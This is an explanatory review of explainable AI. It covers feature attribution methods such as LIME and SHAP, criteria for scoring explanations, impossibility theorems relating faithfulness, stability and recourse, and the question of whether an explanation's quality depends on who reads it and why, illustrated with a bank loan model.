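# How people use model explanations in practice, and why their quality depends on context

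## Explanation methods, their users and the usual ways of scoring them

A machine-learning model learns from past examples how to turn inputs into an output, such as a score, a category or a piece of text. Many of the most accurate models combine their inputs in so many steps that nobody can read the model and see why it produced a particular output. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make such models understandable. The field mainly develops explanation methods, which are procedures that produce a human-readable account of why a model gave an output or how it behaves. A local explanation covers a single output, and a global explanation covers the whole model. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced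 an explanation method.

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans. The model takes four features of an applicant (income, existing debt, years in the current job, and missed payments in the last year) and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the chance that the applicant will repay. The average score is 0.75. One applicant scores 0.55, below the bank's cut-off, and the bank refuses the loan. Several people may want to know why, and researchers have developed quite different kinds of explanations for them.

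### Kinds of explanation

The bank could have avoided much of the difficulty by choosing a readable model. A generalized additive model (GAM) computes one function for each feature and adds up the results, so the bank can plot each function on its own. One curve shows how the score rises with income, and another shows how it falls with missed payments. GAMs can be as accurate as more complex models such as random forests, according to *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020). But if each function uses only one feature, a given amount of debt has to contribute the same to the sum whether the applicant is rich or poor.

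If the bank already runs a more complex model, it needs a post-hoc explanation, one computed after the model has been trained. The most common type in Nauta and colleagues' collection is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. For the refused applicant, the numbers might be −0.15 for missed payments, −0.10 for debt, +0.05 for income and 0 for years in the job. They add up to −0.20, the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Software usually draws them as a bar chart.

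One of the best-known attribution methods is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, using a limited number of features and giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they only have to hold for applications similar to the original.

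In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation revealed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the dataset, which nobody could have spotted from the accuracy figure.

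For images, the equivalent of a bar chart is a saliency map, a heatmap over the picture that marks the pixels that mattered most. A bank might use one to check a model that reads scanned payslips. Nauta and colleagues recount a warning that these maps can look very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that only traces outlines. A map that traces the figures on a payslip may therefore look convincing whatever the model is doing.

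A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For the refused applicant, it might be that two fewer missed payments would have lifted the score above the cut-off. One decision usually has many counterfactual explanations, and some are more useful than others. For example, an explanation that involves a debt the applicant can pay off is more useful than one that requires ten more years in the same job.

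Finally, an explanation can consist of other cases. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents an IBM toolkit of explanation methods, describes a loan officer who wants to check a model's approval of an applicant. The officer looks at similar applicants whose loans were also approved. This kind of explanation doesn't assign numbers to features, and the officer compares the cases.

### The Shapley value

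SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is the attribution method that appears most often in studies of real users. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost or payoff among the players who produced it. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

The rule works by adding features one at a time. Start with all features absent, switch them on in some order, and record how much the output moves when each one arrives. Because the movement can depend on the order, repeat this for every possible order and take each feature's average. For a feature *i* in a set *N* of *n* features, this gives

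$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

Suppose a loan model has two features and computes f(a,b) = a + b + ab, where *a* could be a steady job and *b* a clean payment record. Each feature adds one point, and an applicant with both gets a bonus point. Explaining the output at (1,1) against a reference point of (0,0), where both features are absent, requires four outputs, which are f(0,0) = 0, f(1,0) = 1, f(0,1) = 1 and f(1,1) = 3.

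- If *a* arrives first, the output goes from 0 to 1 and then to 3, so *a* gets 1 and *b* gets 2.
- If *b* arrives first, *b* gets 1 and *a* gets 2.

Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1.5. The two attributions add up to 3, the whole change in output from the reference point. The bonus point belongs to neither feature alone, and the averaging splits it equally between them. If we instead remove each feature separately from the full input, the output drops by 2 each time. These drops sum to 4 because this method counts the bonus twice.

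Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the explanation method has to substitute values for it. The calculation above took these from a single reference point, a method that *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls Baseline Shapley. Lundberg and Lee instead defined SHAP using the model's average output given the features that are present, and in practice approximated that average, often by treating the features as independent. The reference point must also be chosen, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zeros one can mislead because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary.

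Shapley values are also hard to calculate exactly, because the calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants often used for testing, has 20 features, which gives just over a million subsets. In practice, software therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression much like LIME's recovers Shapley values if it has the right weights, and their Kernel SHAP method uses that result.

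### Scoring an explanation without a user

Researchers want a way to rank the hundreds of explanation methods available. Most of the standard scores are context-free criteria, which a computer can calculate without anyone specifying a user, task or goal. The names for these criteria are inconsistent. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) lists the names in use, and what some researchers call stability, others call continuity, reliability or sensitivity. But "sensitivity-n" is a measure of faithfulness.

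**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. Suppose a flaw in the training data makes the loan model give people higher scores for having more debt. A faithful explanation would correctly show this, even though it would look absurd to a loan officer.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by deletion. They replace one feature with a neutral value, record how much the output changes, and repeat this for each of the other features. If the explanation is faithful, the features with large attributions should cause the large changes. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a score of this type, ranging from −1 to 1, where 1 means complete agreement.

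Another variant removes features cumulatively, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compute it as

$$1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H(x^{(k)}) - H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)}) - H(x^{(0)})}$$

where *d* is the number of features, x^(k) is the input without its top *k* features, and *H* is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how uncertain it is. Each term in the sum is the fraction of the total rise in uncertainty that has happened by step *k*. Say there are three features, and removing them in the explanation's order takes uncertainty 70%, then 90%, then 100% of the way up. The score is 1 − (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0)/3, or about 0.13. If the reverse order gives 10%, 30% and 100%, the score is about 0.53. Lower is better, since removing the features that really matter should unsettle the prediction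 quickly.

One weakness of deletion is that swapping out features can create unrealistic applicants, such as someone with no income and thirty years in their current job. The model's behavior on them may reveal little about its behavior on real people. Measures of faithfulness also disagree with each other, so which explanation counts as more faithful can depend on the measure the researcher picked. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which two measures rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, compared how several faithfulness measures ranked explanation methods. One measure correlated moderately with most of the others, at around 0.5 to 0.65, and two did not correlate with the others at all.

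**Stability** is how little an explanation changes between similar inputs. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues nudge the input slightly and divide the change in the attributions by the change in the output:

$$\frac{\lVert \phi(x+\epsilon) - \phi(x) \rVert_2}{|f(x+\epsilon) - f(x)| + \delta}$$

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. If two applicants differ by a few euros of income and get nearly the same score, but the main reason given switches from debt to income, the ratio is large and the explanation counts as unstable. Dividing by the change in output partly accounts for models whose scores change sharply between similar applicants. Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good, because a method that printed the same bar chart for every applicant would have a perfect score.

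**Axioms** are a different sort of standard because researchers can check them by proof. Sundararajan and Najmi list several. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the reference point, as the two attributions of 1.5 did above. Dummy requires any feature the model ignores to get zero. Symmetry requires two features that play identical roles, with identical values, to get equal shares. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of their additive kind satisfies a similar set of axioms, which is a large part of SHAP's appeal.

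The theorem holds only once someone has decided what an absent feature means, so it is weaker support than it seems. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a diabetes model that ended up using only three of its ten features. The version of the Shapley value that averages over the training data still gave the other seven non-zero attributions, whereas Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

**Compactness** is how small an explanation is. The simplest measure is the number of features in the explanation, which LIME caps directly. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues instead divide the sum of the absolute attributions by the square root of the sum of their squares. With four features, this ratio is 2 if the weight is spread evenly and 1 if it is all on a single feature. Researchers generally assume that explanations with lower scores are easier for the reader.

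These criteria conflict with each other. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a tension between faithfulness and complexity. If a model is too complicated to understand, any explanation short enough to read has to leave something out. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value across five datasets, the version with the most compact explanations was also the least stable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends scoring each method on several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible, but a bank that follows the advice still has no rule for weighing conflicting scores.

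### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed sorting evaluations by how close they come to real use. Much of the later literature uses this scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, and uses that task's own measure of success. At the bank, loan officers would decide applications with and without explanations, and researchers would count the bad loans approved and the good ones refused. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much people's own explanations help others do the same task.

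Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks, often using members of the public instead of experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output. These tasks are proxies for the work the explanation is meant to support.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people at all. It uses a formal definition of a good explanation, and all the scores described above belong here.

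Doshi-Velez and Kim considered evaluation with proxies instead of human subjects most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model in question, and possibly also when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. They left open which proxies suit which real applications. They imagined a large table with tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells, from which researchers could learn what tasks with similar needs have in common. They admitted that the table would be expensive to build, since every cell requires a test in a real application.

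Most researchers evaluate explanation methods without testing them on people. Of the 312 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 58% applied some quantitative measure and 33% offered only hand-picked examples. Just 22% included a study with people, and fewer than a quarter of those studies, or about one paper in twenty overall, used domain experts. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) complain that researchers typically optimize explanation methods for narrow technical objectives that have little connection to the methods' claimed uses.

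There are still serious arguments for automated scores, which Nauta and colleagues collect. Small changes in settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than people could judge. User studies are hard to replicate or compare. Participants also tend to favor simple explanations that match what they already expect, which penalizes methods that accurately report strange model behavior. People's preferences are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation is true of the model.

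### Who wants explanations, and for what

The scores don't account for the reader, and readers vary a good deal. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier studies to distinguish six usage contexts, or purposes for which people seek explanations. The table applies them to the loan model and adds a seventh, recourse, which appears in other lists the paper cites. The people and questions in the table are illustrative. A person can move between contexts. For example, a data scientist might debug the model one day and audit it the next.

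| Usage context | Typical person | Question about the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | Data scientist | Is it relying on an error in the data? |
| Capability assessment | Bank manager | For which applicants does it work badly? |
| Decision support | Loan officer | Should I follow this recommendation? |
| Adapting control | Loan officer | How should I adjust the way I use it? |
| Domain learning | Credit analyst | What tends to precede a default? |
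| Model auditing | Regulator or internal auditor | Does it treat some group unfairly? |
| Recourse | Applicant | What can I change to get the loan? |

People who design explanations for banks already assume that no single type will serve everyone. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a follow-up on the IBM toolkit, describes a demonstration with three users. The data scientist gets a readable model of the system's overall behavior, the loan officer gets similar past customers and the outcomes of their loans, and the customer gets a justification of their own result. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) makes the same point with the explanation that a bank denied person A a loan because A's credit score was similar to person B's. This might help an engineer, but it is close to useless to person A.

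These are designers' judgments about what people need, and nobody in these examples measured whether the matched explanation actually worked better.

### Two claims about context

Two different claims are in play when researchers object to general scores, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The weak claim is that general criteria are not enough. An explanation can be faithful, stable and compact and still not help its reader. Evidence that explanations with better scores do not lead to better decisions, quicker debugging or fairer audits would support this claim. But even if the claim is true, one explanation method could still be best for everyone. Perhaps the existing scores are just bad, and a better general score would identify that method.

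The strong claim is that different purposes call for different criteria. Ribeiro and colleagues came close to it in 2016, when they noted that whether an explanation is interpretable depends on its audience. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesized that the differences depend on factors such as the user's time and expertise, and whether the user needs to understand one decision or general patterns. Liao and colleagues give the example of an engineer debugging a model, who may insist on faithfulness, while a layperson using the same model for advice may accept slightly less faithfulness in exchange for a shorter explanation. They also surveyed experts and crowd workers to see whether people rank the criteria differently for different purposes.

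The strong claim needs more evidence than an explanation failing in some setting. Researchers have to compare at least two explanations for at least two purposes and find that their ranking changes. For example, a list of three reasons might work better for a loan officer with five minutes, while a full set of GAM plots might work better for a data scientist looking for errors. If the plots worked better for both, the strong claim would fail for that pair of purposes, even if no existing score had predicted the result.

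There is a good argument for treating faithfulness as a general criterion, because it is hard to think of a purpose that a false account of the model would serve well. An applicant who acts on false reasons, for example, may pay off the wrong debt. But this argument supports a minimum standard more than a complete ranking. Every purpose could require some degree of faithfulness while the importance of compactness, stability and other criteria still varied.

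## Why theory says no single criterion fits every purpose

The idea that an explanation's quality depends on the question is older than explainable AI. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and pointed out that the question's wording usually leaves two things open.

Whether an explanation is good depends partly on the contrast the asker has in mind. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, retell van Fraassen's example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who stresses "Adam" wants to know why nobody else ate it, while someone who stresses "apple" wants to know why Adam didn't eat something else. A good answer to one question can be useless for the other.

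A why-question also depends on a standard of relevance, meaning the kind of information that counts as an answer. When a bank refuses a loan, a data scientist may want to know which features lowered the score, while a lawyer may want to know which rule permits the refusal. Each can get a true answer that would be of little use to the other. For van Fraassen, the person asking sets both the contrast and the standard of relevance, so nobody can judge an explanation without knowing both.

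Most philosophers accept the point about contrast, but many doubt that context matters much beyond that. Harding and colleagues quote Michael Strevens, who compares a philosopher studying how scientists communicate to an astronomer studying atmospheric distortion to see the stars better. On this view, the explanatory facts are the same for everyone, and context only affects which of them people mention. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a related doubt from Ruben, who thinks traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts. If these philosophers are right, there could be one complete account of why a model gave an output, and researchers could score every explanation against it.

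The asker chooses the question, but what the outcome actually depends on still determines which answers are correct. Harding and colleagues discuss Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. Learning about the pills makes the outcome less surprising to a listener who doesn't know that men can't get pregnant. But the pills played no part in the outcome, so they don't explain it, even if the listener is satisfied.

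### How people choose among true explanations

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed over 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main findings is that people want one or two causes, rarely a full list, and choose them largely by comparing what happened with what they expected.

Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Suppose it labels a picture "fly". "It has six legs" is a good explanation of why the program didn't choose "spider", because spiders have eight. It doesn't explain why the program didn't choose "beetle", because beetles also have six. The number of eyes explains that, since flies have five and beetles have two in Miller's simplified table. The statement about legs is equally true of the program in both cases, so a score that ignores the question would rate it the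 same. Contrasts can also make explaining easier because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) notes, someone who answers a contrastive question only needs to understand the difference between two cases, not the other causes.

People sometimes prefer an explanation that is less likely to be true than another. Miller recounts an example about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Oxygen in the atmosphere was certainly a cause, while faulty seals were only a likely one. The seals are still the better explanation because everyone already knows about the oxygen, and it is present at every launch.

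The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, whose experiments Miller also reviews, found that people sometimes prefer a simple explanation to a more likely one. Participants read about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several. When they weren't told how common the diseases were, they chose the single disease. Many still chose it when the disease rates made the combination more likely, although the preference was weaker. Compactness should therefore be used with caution as a criterion, because people may like a short explanation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

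In Miller's review, the experiment by Vasilyeva and colleagues is the most relevant to the strong claim that different purposes call for different criteria. They gave participants different tasks involving organisms, such as sorting them into groups or working out what caused their traits. Participants then rated several types of explanation and preferred those that suited their task. But these ratings don't establish that the preferred explanations helped participants do the task better.

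Harding and colleagues have built a formal model of how the listener's knowledge affects an explanation. In their example, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. Bob knows that a tan could come from being in Rome in sunny weather, or from something else, such as a tanning salon. Three yes-or-no facts (Rome, sun and salon) make eight possible situations, and Alice ends up tanned in five of them. The model treats "because I was in Rome" as true only where being in Rome was an actual cause of the tan. That leaves two situations, both sunny, so Bob learns that it was sunny even though Alice didn't mention the weather.

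If Bob had already known that it rained in Rome all week, the same reply would have left him puzzled. The reply's value depends on what he knows, even though the model's rules for what causes a tan are fixed. SHAP, by contrast, produces the same numbers whether a loan officer has read the whole application or none of it.

### The same applicant against a different reference point

A Shapley value is calculated against a reference point, which is the "rather than that" in the explanation. In the earlier loan model, f(a,b) = a + b + ab, *a* is a steady job and *b* is a clean payment record. An applicant with both has a score of 3. When the reference point is someone with neither, at (0,0), each feature receives 1.5.

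We can now compare the applicant with someone who has a steady job but a poor payment record, at (1,0). That person scores 1 and the applicant scores 3, which leaves 2 points to explain. Both people have steady jobs, so switching *a* changes nothing, whichever feature comes first. Switching *b* raises the output from 1 to 3 in either order, so the attributions are 0 for *a* and 2 for *b*.

| Reference point | Question about the applicant's score of 3 | *a* (job) | *b* (record) |
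|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Why 3 rather than the 0 of someone with neither? | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1,0) | Why 3 rather than the 1 of someone with only the job? | 0 | 2 |
| (0,1) | Why 3 rather than the 1 of someone with only the record? | 2 | 0 |

The attributions satisfy the axioms in every row. They add up to the difference between the two scores, as efficiency requires. The dummy axiom doesn't apply because the model uses both features, and symmetry doesn't require equal shares at (1,0) because the reference values of *a* and *b* differ.

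The three rows all describe the same model and the same applicant correctly, but they rank the features in three different ways. We can't say which feature mattered more until we specify the comparison.

This doesn't yet show that no single criterion fits every purpose, because the right answer can depend on the question even if the same criteria apply to every answer. A defender of SHAP could tell users to pick the reference point that matches their question, and the axioms would then determine a single attribution. That works for users who want to know how to divide up a difference between two scores, but many users want to know something else.

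### Attributions can be no better than guessing

Suppose a refused applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods can fail completely on questions like this.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the same as efficiency, except that it uses the average output over some reference data instead of the output at a single point. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, as a GAM does, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight path from the reference point to the input.

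The user wants to distinguish two hypotheses about how the output behaves when one feature moves by at most a distance δ, for example that it rises and that it falls. They see only the attribution, and they apply some rule to it, such as "a positive number means that more income helps". Specificity is the chance that the rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For every possible rule,

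$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the reference data must include values outside the small range the user is asking about, which is nearly always the case. Second, the model must come from a class flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and vary freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

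A model that depends only on income illustrates the proof. Suppose the reference income is €20,000, with a score of 0.5, and the applicant's income is €40,000, with a score of 0.6. By completeness, the attribution for income must be +0.1. In one possible model, the score rises steadily between the two points and beyond. In another, it rises from 0.5 to 0.7 at €30,000, then falls through 0.6 at €40,000. A small increase in income would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second, but the attribution is +0.1 in both. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any behavior near the input and any attribution, some model in the class has both.

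This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show whether real models cause the same trouble. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues first calculated that, for a family of curves too simple for the theorem to apply, the sign of the attribution would contradict the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, and tested whether attributions revealed which way to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that only look near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

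SHAP's +0.1 correctly states how two scores differ, and the mistake is reading it as advice. The theorem doesn't rule out getting that advice another way. Once the question is precise, anyone who can run the model can test nearby inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features and a model whose output never changes by more than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity.

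The assumption about flexibility matters too, because most attribution methods correctly describe the behavior of a linear model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about how much a user learns about a model from an explanation. Common post-hoc explanations are uninformative unless the user can assume enough about the model, for example that it is simple or robust.

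### No approximation is best over every neighborhood

LIME did better in some of those tests because it fits a simple model to the complex one in a neighborhood of the input, but someone has to choose how large that neighborhood is. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear model in this way. The methods differ in the neighborhood they use and in how they measure the error.

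For the curve f(x) = x² at an input of 1, the line 2x − 1 best describes very small changes. At 1.1 it gives 1.2, close to the true value of 1.21, but at 3 it gives 5 when the true value is 9. The line 4x − 3 is exact at 1 and 3, but at 1.1 it gives 1.4, which is much worse. An applicant who can only change their income a little needs the first line, and someone comparing the applicant with a distant case may need the second.

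Han and colleagues turned this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let *d* be the largest error that the best simple model makes over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighborhood, its largest error in some other neighborhood is at least *d*. This is because the explanation is itself a simple model, so its error must be at least *d* at some input, and any neighborhood that includes this input has an error at least that large.

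The theorem rules nothing out if the model is itself simple, because *d* is then zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. It also doesn't show that the explanation's failure matters, since the neighborhood where it fails might contain only unrealistic applicants. Han and colleagues don't conclude that all explanations are equally good, because there is a best approximation once someone has fixed the neighborhood and the measure of error. Faithfulness is still the criterion, but it is incomplete until someone specifies the range of inputs over which the explanation has to be faithful.

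### Recourse can conflict with stability

The results so far mostly concern the question an explanation answers. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that two of the criteria, recourse and robustness, can be incompatible.

One criterion is recourse sensitivity, a minimal requirement for useful advice. Suppose a person can change their features by up to a distance δ and wants to achieve some minimum improvement. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if it points toward a change that works for every person who has one within that distance. If several directions work, it may point in any of them, and if none do, it may return anything. The other criterion is robustness, a mathematical version of stability. Here it means that the attribution is a continuous function of the input, so tiny differences between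 applicants never make the explanation jump.

Fokkema and colleagues assume that the improvement depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and that some mild technical conditions hold. They prove that, under these assumptions, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

The curve x² again shows why. Suppose a person can move x by up to 2 and wants to raise the score by at least 1. Moving right works if x is at least −0.75, since (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4. By symmetry, moving left works if x is at most 0.75. Below −0.75 only left works, so the attribution must be negative, and above 0.75 only right works, so it must be positive. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between. At that point, the person could raise the score enough by moving either way, but the explanation gives them no direction.

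Fokkema and colleagues built a model that rejects portraits with too little contrast between the person and the background, an example based on a coauthor's struggle to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. For one rejected portrait, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all produced saliency maps that gave every pixel the same value. Making the whole picture lighter or darker doesn't change the contrast, so none of the maps showed how to get the portrait accepted, although darkening the background would have worked.

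The conflict doesn't arise for linear classifiers, or for any other classifier whose accepted inputs form a convex region, where the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the region. In that case, an explanation can point to the nearest accepted input and satisfy both criteria. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving people a set of options instead of a single direction, because a set can change gradually. If they had to choose between the two criteria, they would prioritize recourse.

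This theorem supports the strong claim more than the other two do. An applicant needs a direction that works, even if an almost identical applicant gets the opposite one. An auditor checking whether the bank gives similar people similar reasons may care more about stability. For some models, no single attribution can satisfy both, so how much each criterion matters has to depend on the purpose. But the proof is about models and attributions, and doesn't show how often applicants or auditors run into this problem.

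*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related conflict. No ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Stable here means that the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained, not that it stays the same for similar inputs. The computer-checked proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use the features differently. Suppose income and rent are strongly correlated, and one model relies more on income while an equally good one relies more on rent. A fixed ranking is wrong about one of the models, and a ranking that follows each model changes with retraining. The remaining option is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

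### The case for faithfulness as a minimum

These theorems mostly describe ways people can be misled. That supports treating faithfulness as a minimum standard for every purpose, and none of the theorems is a reason to accept a false explanation.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers must keep faithfulness strictly separate from plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

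Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human judgments of quality. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. More surprisingly, they argue that the test should not rely on how well people perform with explanations either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted words, and they would make better decisions, but the highlights would not show which words the model had used.

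Some researchers prefer to judge explanations by whether people can understand them. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then had a language model write explanations based on the cues they mentioned. When 166 people compared these with highlighted words, the written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust and persuasiveness. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, such ratings can't show that the explanations describe what the classifier did, and an explanation built around what people already believe could easily be persuasive without being true. Ratings can be misleading in simpler cases too. In two experiments in *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation*, people rated explanations with irrelevant details higher than abstract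 ones, and about as high as those with relevant details.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how far a misleading explanation can change people's minds. They recruited 47 law students familiar with bail decisions and asked them which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant is risky to release. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court.

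Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two features that the students wanted. They produced three explanations of the model, each a set of if-then rules, and measured each one's fidelity, which is how often its rules give the same prediction as the model. They then showed each of 41 students either the model itself or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

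| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both pairs | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither pair | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted pair | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

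Each group had only around ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap is very large, and the students' written reasons also focused on race and gender. They were willing to deploy a model that nearly everyone who saw its actual rules rejected, even though they had been warned that the explanations showed only correlations.

The experiment is strong evidence that winning trust is the wrong goal, but it also counts against using an automatic faithfulness score as the minimum standard, because the misleading explanations had high fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. If two features always have the same value, a rule based on one will match a model based on the other in every case. The rule then reproduces the model's outputs but misidentifies the feature behind them.

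### How much faithfulness, and about what

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) describe faithfulness as typically necessary but rarely sufficient. They allow a possible exception for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation system, for example, would help this user without being faithful at all.

The exception is narrower than it looks. The highlights warn users that the model is probably wrong, and a plain label reading "probably wrong" would do the same without suggesting anything false about the model's reasoning. An auditor who took the highlights for reasons would be badly misled. Faithfulness therefore seems to be a minimum requirement wherever someone presents an output as an account of the model and someone else relies on it as one. That covers nearly all the contexts in which people ask for explanations,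 which is a point in favor of context-free criteria.

But this minimum leaves open some questions that depend on the explanation's purpose, including which facts about the model it has to get right. The misleading bail rules match the model's predictions about 98% of the time, so they would serve a clerk who only wants to predict which defendants the model will mark as risky. But they would be dangerous for a court that wants to know whether the model uses race.

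Another gap is how much the explanation has to cover. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a saliency map that correctly highlights a breast lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, the map is accurate but adds nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next. Coverage and accuracy can also conflict. In a study described by Miller, Kulesza and colleagues explained song recommendations to listeners, varying how correct the explanations were and how many of the causes they included. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave listeners the best understanding of the system but took more effort to use. Complete explanations with some inaccuracies improved understanding more than accurate ones that left causes out, although the inaccuracies reduced trust.

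The last gap is how much error to allow. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and work out when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice, which may vary by model, task or input. How faithful is enough also depends on the context in which the explanation is used. A mistake about one minor feature might not matter to a loan officer deciding whether to take a second look at an application, but it matters a great deal to an applicant who spends a year trying to improve that feature. Decision theory offers one way to calculate how much harm a given error does, but only experiments can show whether a higher faithfulness score makes an explanation more useful to the loan officer or the applicant.

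## Interviews about who uses explanations at work and why

Theory can show that an explanation's quality depends on its purpose, but not which purposes people have at work, so several groups of researchers have interviewed people who build or use models. Interviews are a good way to learn why people want explanations, what gets in their way and what their employers expect of them. But they don't reliably show whether explanations work, because an engineer who calls a chart helpful may have misread it. For example, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists they watched using explanation tools often trusted the results too much.

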